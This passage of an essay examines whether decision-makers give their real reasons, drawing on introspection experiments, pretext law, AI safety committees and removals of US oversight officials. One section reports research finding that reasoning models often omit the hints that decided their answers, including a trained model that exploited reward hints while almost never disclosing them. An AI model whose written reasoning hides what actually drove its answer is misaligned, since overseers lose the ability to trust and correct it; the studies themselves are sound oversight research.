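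Some of that support comes from *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005). The researchers showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and at most 26% counting those they mentioned later. They explained choices they hadn't made in as much detail and with as much confidence as their real ones. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, though others described the face they had actually chosen.

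Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap and kept quiet out of politeness. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports that the same research group got similar results with jam and tea at a market, where shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?* (2013), Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with faces, but had a skilled interviewer help some participants recall how they had chosen. Those participants detected 80% of the swaps. People may therefore know more about their reasons than they give when just asked why.

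Choosing between two faces is also very different from dismissing a chief executive. The closest evidence about serious decisions comes from judges. Liu, Klöhn and Spamann (2019), in *Precedent and Chinese Judges*, had 48 Chinese judges decide an invented appeal on a computer, with up to an hour to read the papers. Each judge received one of three earlier cases at random. Of the judges whose earlier case strongly favoured the defendant, 60% reversed the conviction, compared with 14% and 18% in the other two groups. Only 29% of all the judges mentioned the earlier case in their opinions.

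These judges may have known what had influenced them. China's Supreme People's Court forbids courts to cite most earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment, so it was proper to leave the case out. A rule about which reasons are acceptable can thus lead judges to omit their real reason without intending to deceive anyone. In later experiments, *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) found that judges influenced by an improper factor could use a range of legal techniques to justify the result.

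Employers can do the same with qualifications. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (2004), Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley asked men to choose between a man and a woman for a job in construction. One candidate had more education and the other had more experience. Participants tended to prefer the man whichever advantage he had, and to say that advantage was the important one. Education and experience are both good reasons to hire someone, so the bias shows only when the candidates swap qualifications and the stated reason changes with them.

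### Honest mistakes and the law of pretext

American courts developed the honest-belief defence mainly for mistakes about other people, but these experiments suggest that people also make honest mistakes about themselves. A court that tests only for lies will miss any bias that decision-makers don't notice in themselves, but if it treats every false reason as a lie, it will condemn some honest people.

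The findings weaken Justice O'Connor's argument in *Reeves* that an employer knows better than anyone why it acted. That is often true, but less often than she assumed. Changing explanations are also weaker evidence of lying than they look, because someone who works out a plausible reason each time a lawyer asks may arrive at a different one in good faith.

The same-decision test has a bigger problem, because people can be bad at judging what they would otherwise have done. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley in which people overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure in another room. They were less likely to help if they knew others could hear it too, but they insisted that the other people had made no difference. Such testimony is weak evidence even when it is sincere, which supports Lord Mance's doubts about the test in *Eclairs*. Researchers avoid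 the problem by comparing groups, but a court usually has one decision before it and can at best compare it with similar decisions by the same person.

These findings offer Wilbur Ross little defense, because the best laboratory examples involve influences that people had no reason to notice, such as where a pair of stockings lay on a table. Ross's staff asked one agency after another to request the citizenship question, and people are unlikely to do that without noticing. When emails and drafts show what people were trying to achieve, a court doesn't need to rely on their ability to introspect.

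### When having to explain improves a decision

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to others. They found that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. People have to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will need to explain themselves. It also helps if they don't know what their audience thinks, and if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and cares more about how they decided than about the result.

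Other kinds of accountability do little good. People who know what their audience wants tend to shift their judgments towards it, and people who have already committed to a position tend to look for arguments that they were right. Accountability can even make judgments worse. In one line of research, people predicting students' grades gave more weight to irrelevant personal details when they expected to justify their predictions, presumably because they were trying to use all the information they had.

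Many legal duties to give reasons are badly timed by this standard. California's, for example, lets developers justify a change to a safety framework after making it. Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen tested one remedy in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). Participants favoured a man for police chief by adjusting what they said the job required, but the preference disappeared when they had to rate the importance of the criteria before learning the applicant's sex.

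In *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, Zhuang Liu (2016) gave 145 Chinese judges a case about a woman who chased three robbers in her car and hit their motorcycle, killing one of them. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in lawful self-defence. Half of them also read that the stolen money was a bribe she had taken that day, which should not have affected the decision. To test the effect of timing, Liu had some judges rule at once, some write their reasons first, and some wait a minute before ruling.

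| Procedure | Average sentence without the bribe | Average sentence with the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| Ruled at once | 0.74 years | 2.04 years |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years |
| Waited one minute | 0.65 years | 0.98 years |

Writing reasons first cut the effect of the bribe from 1.3 years to about four months. In a second case, Liu tested the effect of a recent theft conviction, which judges are supposed to consider. It lengthened sentences by about a year whether or not judges wrote their reasons first. Writing first therefore seems to have reduced the influence of the irrelevant fact without making judges ignore relevant ones. Judges who wrote first were also less confident in their rulings on the woman's case, averaging 64% instead of 72%.

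The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each group had only about 24 judges, and the change in the bribe's effect when judges wrote reasons was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. The differences in conviction rates could easily have been due to chance. Waiting a minute worked about as well as writing reasons, so the benefit may come from stopping to think rather than from the reasons themselves.

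Liu's results still give some support to Deeks's view that written reasons improve decisions even when they are kept secret. In a separate experiment, Liu told some judges that law students would discuss their anonymous decisions, and this had no detectable effect. He suspected the prospect might have been too mild to affect them.

The published version, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu 2018), also tests what happens when someone else writes the reasons, as law clerks do for many judges. Delegating the writing reinforced the judges' biases. This finding matters more now that officials can delegate the writing to a chatbot.

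### A model's account of its own answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this reasoning states the real reason for the answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

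Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The rates fell to 20% and 29% for more troubling hints, such as a message implying that the model had obtained the answer without authorisation. Explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that included it, so lack of space was not the problem. The researchers also trained a model in six settings that rewarded it for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to follow them more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings its reasoning mentioned the hint in under 2% of cases.

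Those models date from early 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Planting a hint also creates an unusual situation. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) instead used ordinary questions and looked for contradictions, such as a model arguing both that X is bigger than Y and that Y is bigger than X. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. But this method misses cases where a model leaves out what drove its answer without contradicting itself.

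*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) deleted individual steps from the reasoning of 16 models to see whether their answers changed. For most general-purpose models they rarely did, which suggests the written steps had little effect on the answers. By contrast, removing a step changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, though only 24% of the time on medical questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites other work that found reasoning more trustworthy when a model needs it to reach the answer. But even when every step matters, the reasoning may leave out a hint that decided the answer, much as the OpenAI board's reason for dismissing Sam Altman was probably true but incomplete.

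The same-decision test requires guesswork about a human being, but anyone with access to a model can run it as an experiment. A regulator that wants to know whether a model rejected an applicant because of her age can change the age, run the model again and compare the answers. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses counterfactual experiments of this kind to evaluate models' explanations. Without planting hints, it found cases in which the chain of thought left out important parts of a decision.

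### Reasons that officials did not write

AI can draft fluent reasons for an official's decision in seconds, whether or not anyone has thought about the case. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners?* (Pasquale, 2025) discusses a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google system in unemployment benefit appeals. The system reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, then drafts a recommendation with its own analysis. A human referee signs the draft if they agree with it. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

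Pasquale objects that this could turn the referee into a rubber stamp, and that the law sometimes requires officials to do the thinking themselves. In the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman*, a minister had a statutory duty to consider people's submissions about a sacred site but relied on a summary. The court held that he had to consider the submissions himself. Pasquale finds no equally direct duty in the United States, although he thinks the requirement that agencies "articulate" an explanation suggests a similar one.

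Pasquale also argues that AI differs from a law clerk because it is "merely a next-token predictor". This is his weaker point, because how a system produces an argument doesn't determine whether the argument is good. A referee who reads the evidence, tests the draft against it and finds the draft persuasive has arguably made its reasons her own. Rubber-stamping is also much older than AI, as he acknowledges. His worry about who has done the thinking is harder to answer. Liu's finding on delegation supports it, and a referee with a five-minute target has little time to discover that the draft is wrong.

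Nevada's system drafts its analysis before the referee decides. In 2025, by contrast, federal officials used a chatbot to find grounds for cancelling grants they already wanted to cancel. That April, the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, describes how it happened, relying on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

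President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The endowment's staff rated its grants for such connections. Justin Fox of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting office, then searched the grants that the staff had marked "N/A" for more to terminate. He pasted short descriptions of them into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He wanted a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term.

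ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry lobbied city governments. In its explanation, it summarised the project and added "#DEI". It also flagged a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and a project to recover ancient Jewish writings. Fox put the answers in a "DEI Rationale" column in the spreadsheets of grants to cancel. Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, did not know that a chatbot had written the answers. When lawyers later showed him examples, he agreed that some made no sense.

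The rationales probably had little effect on which grants were cancelled. McDonald asked Fox to spare any grant whose rationale showed that it was unrelated to DEI, and Fox and a colleague refused. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its cancellation lists and spared about 40. McDonald testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate". If so, DOGE listed the grants because the Biden administration had awarded them, and the column of rationales made cancelling nearly all of them look like a review of individual projects.

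The grant holders never saw those rationales. DOGE sent out form letters over McDonald's typed signature, and one version said that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms. Nobody had found that any particular recipient had broken its terms. The reasons in the letters therefore differed from both the chatbot's reasons and the apparent motive.

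McMahon ruled for the grant holders on 7 May 2026, a date given by ACLS (2026), one of the plaintiffs. She held that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. According to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*, she permanently barred the government from enforcing them. The ruling did not depend on the use of AI, and a human assistant with the same instructions might have written equally bad rationales. But the assistant would have needed weeks, and might have asked what DEI meant or told McDonald what was going on.

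The government first gave the court an administrative record of 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. McMahon cited the census ruling and found that this record did not show how anyone had chosen the grants. She ordered the government to complete it, and the government produced about 3,700 more documents. They included a spreadsheet with Fox's question and more than a thousand of the chatbot's answers, which is a fuller record than most human drafters leave.

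## Whether AI oversight bodies should have to give their real reasons

The disputes described so far came out differently partly because of who could demand a reason, when the decision-maker had to commit to it, what evidence could contradict it, and what followed if it was false.

| Decision-maker | Who can demand reasons | When the reasons become fixed | What can contradict them | What follows if they are false |
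|---|---|---|---|---|
| US agency | Anyone harmed who is able to sue | When the agency acts | The administrative record, plus outside evidence after a strong showing of bad faith | A court can set the decision aside or send it back |
| US employer | A worker who sues over an unlawful motive | Usually during the lawsuit | Documents, testimony and the treatment of other workers | A jury may infer the unlawful motive |
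| Delaware directors in a fight for control | Shareholders who sue | Usually in court | Minutes, testimony and the fit between threat and response | A court can undo what the board did |
| OpenAI's board in 2023 | Almost nobody | On the day, but too vaguely to test | A memo and testimony that emerged much later | Nothing in law |
| Platform under the EU's content rules | The user whose post it restricts | When it restricts the post | Timestamps and the platform's own totals | A court ruling or action by the Commission |
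| Meta's Oversight Board | The public, under the board's charter | On publication | Very little, because panels meet in private | Nothing in statute |

It is hard to show that a reason is false if it keeps changing. Ross put his in a memo, so the census plaintiffs could use his earlier emails to challenge it. The OpenAI directors also published theirs at once, but it was so vague that hardly any fact could have contradicted it. A duty to give reasons therefore needs both a deadline and a minimum level of detail to be useful.

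Most of the lawsuits were started by people who knew that a decision had hurt them. When an AI oversight body blocks a release, the developer knows this too, will want to know why, and can afford lawyers. But if the body clears a dangerous model, nobody has an injury to complain about until something goes wrong, and even then the people harmed may never learn that anyone had doubts. If the body had to give its real reasons only when someone complained, its members would find it safer to approve releases. The duty should therefore apply to every clearance, even if nobody complains.

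### A safety committee with a launch date

Suppose an AI developer has a five-member safety committee that can stop a release. The company's safety framework forbids selling any model that gives usable help with a dangerous laboratory procedure in more than 1% of attempts. Three weeks before a launch, testers report that the new model gave such help in 14 of 200 attempts. Engineers add a filter, and in a second test, finished eight days before the launch, the model helps in 1 of 200 attempts.

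The testers ask for a third test with 2,000 attempts, which would take two weeks because biologists have to read every answer. The chief executive tells the committee that a delay would cost the company a large contract. The committee clears the model by three votes to two. The reasons it then writes down depend on what it has a duty to disclose.

1. No duty. "The committee has cleared the model for release." A reviewer could check that the vote took place and that the committee had the power to hold it.
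2. Some reason. "The committee has cleared the model because the remaining risk is acceptable." A reviewer could check that the statement contains a reason. The committee could use the same sentence for any model.
3. An adequate reason. "The model first gave usable help in 14 of 200 attempts, above our 1% limit. With a new filter it did so once in 200, or 0.5%. We concluded that the filter brings the risk within the limit." A reviewer could read the test logs, repeat the test and ask whether the figures support the conclusion. They support it only weakly, since a model with a true rate of 2%, twice the limit, would do this well about 9% of the time.
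4. The real reason. The committee gives the same figures and adds: "Our testers wanted a third test. We did not wait for it, because the launch was eight days away and a delay would have cost a large contract. Two of us voted against release." A reviewer could compare this with the minutes, ask the testers what they had requested, and look at what the committee did with earlier borderline results when no launch was near.

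The third statement is entirely true, and it probably isn't a pretext under the census ruling if the majority did put some trust in the filter. A reviewer who knew statistics might notice the small sample, ask why nobody ran a larger test, and discover the launch date. But that reviewer would need the logs and time to study them, whereas anyone who read the fourth statement would see the problem immediately. By Schauer's argument, the fourth statement would also commit the committee to its reason, so the next time it wanted to put a contract ahead of a test, it would have to say so again or explain what had changed.

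### The case for a duty

Committee members have the most freedom where the written rules run out, which happens often in AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that companies in other safety-critical fields often have to show, before they go ahead, that they can't reasonably reduce a risk any further. Some researchers want AI developers to base release decisions on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough. The methods are still new, and developers have little guidance on how to use test results in a safety case. A committee can therefore approve a model to meet a launch date without breaking a rule. A safety case wouldn't reveal this, because it covers the model's safety and not the committee's reasons for approving it.

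Outsiders usually can't check the technical facts. Söderlund (2025), in *High-risk AI transparency?*, explains that AI companies rely so heavily on trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements that even a simple decision tree can be a black box to everyone else. The census plaintiffs could compare the Census Bureau's own analysis with Ross's. Readers of the third statement would have to take the committee's word for the test results, so its honesty matters more.

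There is also some evidence of why a committee might hide a commercial reason, though it doesn't show that any has. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the two companies' internal debates, and reports that employees and researchers said they feared executives would choose profits over safety. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and complained that the company rushes from launch to launch with too little room for care. OpenAI says it keeps strengthening its safety practices, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that the company may hold back "even when it costs us".

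In some companies, the executives who want a launch also judge whether the safety work was honest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, under which executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on release. The same officers must assess whether the recommendation they receive reflects a good-faith attempt to find the model's limits and reduce its risks. The assessors gave this developer 75% for its rules on release decisions and zero for a management-level risk committee, because they found none in its policy.

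Mills also reports a debate about keeping the most powerful models inside the companies that build them. If companies do this, a duty that covers only public releases would miss the most important decisions, so it should cover internal use as well.

Thorlin sees the rule against pretext as a response to the abuse of expertise. Congress gives agencies power because of what they are supposed to know, and an agency that lies about why it acted weakens its claim to that power. This argument fits AI safety committees well, since people defer to them for much the same reason. If a committee's members really made a decision because of a contract, they used their technical standing to settle a commercial question on which they have no special knowledge.

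In *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court*, Eidelson reads the census and DACA rulings as efforts to make the Trump administration answer politically for its choices. The Regulatory Review's *Rejecting Two-Faced Explanations by Agencies* (2021) summarises his view as being that pretexts are wrong because the public can't evaluate an agency's real reasons and so can't hold it to account. This argument works best for public regulators, whose superiors face elections. Nobody elects a company's safety committee, but legislators decide whether to leave such committees in charge, and they would want to know how often a committee has let a launch date outweigh a test.

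Few writers seem to have applied these arguments to AI oversight bodies. Yoshino and Lemos, who both sit on Meta's Oversight Board, come closest in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026). They urge AI companies to create independent bodies that publish reasoned decisions, with funding the company can't withdraw and members it can remove only for cause. They say Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees now hold a majority on the company's board, works in "near-total opacity". Its governing agreement is unpublished, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders keep little-understood powers to override it.

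Yoshino and Lemos recommend something close to their own institution, though they admit it is far from perfect. They also don't discuss what should happen when a published reason is false.

Other authors address related questions. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* calls on the company to publish the trust agreement, or at least to let an auditor read it and report. That would reveal the trustees' powers but not the reasons for their decisions. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) suggests requiring AI systems to give legally valid justifications, as people already expect of human decision-makers, but the proposal doesn't cover the people who oversee those systems. Opponents of requiring AI oversight bodies to give their real reasons are even harder to find, so the objections below come mostly from debates about judges and government agencies.

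### Objections and possible answers

#### Frank discussion

People may speak less freely if they expect to explain themselves later. According to *Judicial Sincerity*, critics of judicial candour say it erodes collegiality and leads to fractured opinions. A committee member with a half-formed worry might keep quiet if it could end up in a public statement. American courts protect juries from inquiry partly to preserve the legitimacy of their verdicts. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), which Thorlin cites, the Supreme Court let a verdict stand even though jurors had used alcohol, marijuana and cocaine during the trial.

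A committee can give its reasons without publishing its discussion. The fourth statement in the example discloses the vote and what decided it, but not who argued for what. Meta's Oversight Board already publishes disagreements without naming the members involved.

The harder case is when members agree on a result for different reasons. Deeks, in *Secret Reason-Giving*, describes a group of lawyers from several US national security agencies who have sometimes agreed that an operation was lawful without agreeing why, and settled for the simplest statement everyone could accept. In the invented committee, one member of the majority might have trusted the filter, another wanted the contract, and the third thought the 1% limit too strict. The committee would then have no single real reason. Each member could write a few lines giving their own reasons before the vote, and the committee's statement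 could report how many relied on each reason. The experiments on judges weakly suggest that writing first may also improve the decision.

#### Security

Some findings are dangerous to publish. A precise account of how the model helped with the laboratory procedure could help someone carry it out. The committee could publish a short version and give the full one to a reviewer who has a duty of confidentiality. Söderlund argues that the EU's AI Act already gives public oversight bodies access to companies' secrets on these terms.

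Deeks thinks reasons given in secret are worse than public ones but much better than none. Officials who write them still have to satisfy colleagues, and they know that a leak or a later administration could expose weak reasoning. Privacy can also help, because people who aren't trying to impress the public may stay closer to the facts.

But she admits that a small, like-minded audience can accept terrible reasons. US officials relied for several years on secret legal memos that approved harsh interrogation. Secret reasons can also contain almost no explanation, since an official may justify classifying a document just by citing "section 1.4(b)" of an executive order. The public may be reassured by a process it can't inspect. So the reviewer should have no stake in the launch and be free to object. The reasons should also become public eventually. US rules call for most classified records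 to be declassified after 25 years, but two or three years might be enough for an AI model.

An oversight body could also call a reason sensitive to avoid embarrassment. Just Security describes a case in which the US government, without explanation, took away the security clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers. A judge ordered the government to restore it after concluding that the real motive was retaliation. The committee should therefore only be able to ask for a reason to be withheld, and the reviewer should decide.

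#### Emergencies

If testers discover that a model already on sale is helping criminals break into hospitals, the committee should not delay shutting it down to write full reasons. It could act with a two-sentence explanation and give full reasons within, say, two weeks. The short explanation would have to state the actual ground for the decision, and, as in *Regents*, the full reasons could expand on that ground but not replace it.

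This exception for emergencies should be narrow. Deeks points out that even after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration took several weeks to begin military operations, which was long enough to write down some reasons. An emergency is also nearly always a reason to stop a model, so a committee would rarely have to release one before explaining why.

#### Lawsuits

A developer that wants to escape regulation could claim pretext every time a regulator rules against it, then demand emails and testimony from the regulator's staff. Even a hopeless claim might delay a safety order for months or make a small agency reluctant to issue one. Justice Thomas raised a similar fear in the census case.

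This objection is strongest against a duty on public regulators. A company's committee could be required to give a reviewer its real reasons without anyone gaining a new right to sue. A court could require good evidence of a regulator's bad faith before allowing a search for more, as Thorlin proposes. It could also leave a safety order in force while the regulator gave its real reasons, so that a developer would gain little from suing just to cause delay.

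#### Lawyers' prose

Once critics can use a committee's statement of reasons against it, lawyers will probably write the statement, and it may become boilerplate like that which British companies and online platforms already produce. Murray notes that experts' real grounds may also be too complex to explain easily. An experienced tester may distrust a model for good reasons that she can't yet explain in a paragraph, and a lawyer would probably replace her doubt with something that sounds more rigorous.

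This may be the best argument against a duty, and there is only a partial answer to it. Instead of an essay, a charter could require the committee to report what the tests found, what the testers recommended, whether anyone mentioned a launch date, a contract, a competitor or a political request, and what result would have changed the decision. Lawyers have less room to polish short factual answers than a long explanation. The committee should also be free to pause a release because its best tester distrusts the model, and to give that as its reason.

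### Adequate reasons without a search for motives

Oversight bodies could avoid most of these problems by following Murray's rule for agencies. The rule requires adequate reasons and treats a false reason only as evidence of a forbidden motive. On this view, if the model is safe, it doesn't matter that the committee also wanted the contract. Murray adds that some false reasons are harmless or even kind, as when an employer dismisses someone for being bad at the job but blames the budget.

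Murray's approach needs a list of forbidden motives. Discrimination law has one, but most AI oversight bodies do not, and no general rule requires a safety committee to ignore revenue. OpenAI is a partial exception, because its directors must consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security. If they gave a false reason for a release, it could help show that they had considered profit. Other companies could write the same rule into their charters, and this approach would then achieve much of what a duty to give the real reason would.

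A reviewer would still be judging adequacy on facts the committee had chosen to report. The third statement in the example omits the testers' request for another test. A reviewer who didn't know about the launch date might accept the 0.5%, but one who did would look for that kind of omission. Knowing the motive is therefore useful even to a reviewer who cares only about safety.

### What each kind of body should owe

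Company boards, committees and trusts most need a duty to give their real reasons. They work alongside people who profit from a launch, and hardly any law makes them explain themselves. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic designed the trust partly because the company's legal form doesn't make its directors directly accountable to the public, but the trustees don't owe the public an explanation either.

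An AI oversight body should give an independent reviewer its full reasons for every clearance and publish a shorter version. Both versions should mention any commercial consideration that affected the result. Decisions about people need more privacy, because directors may have to protect their sources, as OpenAI's directors did. Even then, directors who publicly accuse a chief executive of dishonesty should name at least one incident they can document.

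Sincerity seems a better standard for outside auditors, because their main product is an opinion. The public needs to know that the firm believes its report and that a second firm could repeat the tests. It doesn't need to know everything the auditors hoped to gain. They should still disclose who paid them, what the developer refused to show them, and any finding they dropped after the developer complained. The companies that signed the White House accord could put these terms in their auditors' contracts. An outside board that can block a release is making a decision, however, so it should have to give the same kind of reasons as a company's own committee.

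Public regulators need the smallest change, since administrative law already covers their binding decisions. Requiring them to explain all their motives would have a drawback, because Thorlin accepts that tolerating pretexts gives elected presidents more influence over agencies. But a president can exert that influence openly. A regulator that delays a model because the White House asked should be able to say so, and should then have to defend the delay on its merits.

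The larger gap is in informal work, which administrative law mostly doesn't reach. Officials who talk a developer into a delay, or decide to leave a model alone, could write a short dated note each time, open to a legislative committee. The notes would give developers no new grounds to sue. National security, where secrecy matters at least as much, has a precedent. Deeks describes a law for the 2018 fiscal year that requires the executive branch to give Congress its legal, factual and policy reasons whenever it changes its rules for using military force. Lawmakers can challenge those reasons even when the public never sees them.

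## How a duty to give real reasons could be enforced

Congress has already imposed one strict duty to give reasons, which President Trump ignored. Since December 2022, a president who removes an inspector general has had to give Congress detailed reasons 30 days in advance. In January 2025, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general by email without doing so. A judge ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

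### The inspectors general

Inspectors general are "independent, nonpartisan officials" who look for waste, fraud and abuse inside federal agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). The President can remove the ones he appoints for any reason, and Congress has mostly regulated how he explains the removal. An earlier version of the law required him to notify Congress. The Congressional Research Service's *Removal of Inspectors General* (2024) notes that at least one court thought it enough for him to say he had lost confidence in the official. The current version requires a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted in Congressional Research Service, 2025).

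The new wording seems to have worked when a president was willing to follow it. In 2024 President Biden removed the inspector general of the Railroad Retirement Board, writing that he no longer had the "fullest confidence" in the official. This reason was close to the old formula, but White House lawyers added that investigators had found "credible evidence" of abusive treatment of staff and an attempt to impede their inquiry. Senator Chuck Grassley still complained that the notice lacked detail.

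AccessWDUN (2025) reported that Trump's identical two-sentence emails gave "changing priorities" as the reason. Congress got no notice. Four days later Grassley and Durbin (2025), the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked Trump in a letter to provide the missing reasons "immediately".

Nobody can say with confidence whether "changing priorities" was a pretext. American Oversight's *Trump's Illegal Firing of Inspectors General* notes that some of those dismissed had looked into matters affecting Elon Musk's businesses. The Defense Department's inspector general, Robert Storch, had opened a review of whether SpaceX was following rules for protecting state secrets. But Trump removed the inspectors general of nearly every cabinet agency at once, which fits a general wish to replace them at least as well as it fits a motive connected to Musk. The stated reason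 was too vague to be evidence for or against either explanation, as was the OpenAI board's complaint about Sam Altman's candour.

Storch and seven others sued. On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes wrote, "President Trump violated the IGA. That much is obvious," as The Washington Times (2025) reported. She still refused to reinstate them, because an injunction requires irreparable harm and she held that losing 30 days in office did not qualify, according to Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025). If she had reinstated them, Trump could have sent Congress the notice and removed them again a month later.

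Reyes did not decide whether the statute is constitutional, and she paused the case until the Supreme Court ruled on a related one. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* shows no appeal as of 20 July 2026, when Reyes told both sides to prepare for summary judgment. Back pay is probably the most the inspectors general can still win.

Reyes followed the ordinary rules on injunctions, but she weighed the wrong loss. The President owed his reasons to Congress, which would have had a month to question them while the inspectors general were still at work. Some senators filed a brief supporting the lawsuit, but Congress was not a party, so the loss of that month did not count as an injury to the plaintiffs. By the time Reyes ruled, Trump had nominated replacements for four of the eight. *Trump Fired the Watchdogs. Their Replacements Have a Different Mission*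 (2026) describes one new inspector general, a former Republican congressman, who spent weeks praising the President and attacking one of his rivals.

### Protecting overseers after *Slaughter* and *Cook*

People who could expose a false reason won't do so for long if the person who gave it can fire them. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court issued two rulings on how far Congress can protect federal officials from being fired.

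The ABA Journal reports that Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without giving a cause, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court held, six to three, that this protection was unconstitutional because commissioners exercise executive power and the President must be able to remove them at will. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that only then can such officials "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket, *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*).

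The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can probably now fire the members of dozens of similar agencies without cause. A federal AI commission that wrote binding rules or sued developers would almost certainly be in the same position. Its members could still bring a constitutional claim, but otherwise a false reason for firing them would not matter, because the President would not need a reason.

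The other case concerned Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump said he was removing her over allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. She calls this "a manufactured pretext" for punishing her votes on interest rates, according to Semafor's *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor — for now*.

The Court ruled for her, five to four. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains, the Court upheld the governors' protection because of the country's history of independent central banking. It also held that courts can review whether the President has cause, that a governor must have notice and a chance to answer with evidence before removal, and that a judge can keep the governor in office during the lawsuit.

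The Court did not decide whether the fraud allegation was true or serious enough, or whether it was the real reason. Axios' *2 Supreme Court rulings treat the Fed as an exception* (2026) points out that a president could still fire a governor by establishing cause more carefully. *Cook* therefore protects better against a hasty pretext than against a well-prepared one. But a hearing forces the President to commit to a charge while the official still has her job and access to her files.

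A duty to explain a dismissal is much easier to enforce when some explanations aren't good enough. That is largely why the inspectors general lost and Cook stayed in office. The President can remove an inspector general for any reason he is willing to write down, so reinstatement would have given them only another month. He can remove Cook only for cause, so she keeps her job if his reason fails.

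Courts are still working out what this means for less senior officials. In July 2025 the Justice Department fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, in an email that cited Article II of the Constitution, which sets out the President's powers. She says she was really fired because of her father, the former FBI director James Comey, or her perceived politics. Furman (2026), in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice*, explains that a civil service statute allows such removals only for cause and after notice and a chance to respond. According to Wagner (2026) in *Judge*, Furman held in October that the firing violated that statute and the separation of powers.

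In December a judge allowed a challenge to a similar firing to proceed, according to Wagner's *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026). The administration is meanwhile trying to limit *Cook*. It argues that the ruling doesn't entitle the head of the Copyright Office to stay in her post while she sues, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

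#### What a charter can do that Congress can't

*Slaughter* limits Congress, not private companies, so an AI developer could give the members of its safety committee stronger protection than Congress can give a trade commissioner. It could model that protection on the rules for removing inspectors general at some federal agencies. Where a board runs the agency, two-thirds of its members must agree in writing to the removal, and the Postal Service requires cause and the votes of seven of its nine governors, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

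A developer's charter could combine these rules with *Cook* by letting the company remove a committee member only for listed causes, by a two-thirds vote, after written reasons and a reply. The removal would take effect 30 days after an outside reviewer received the reasons, and would have no effect without them. This would prevent the company from dismissing a member before any dispute about notice was settled, as Trump did.

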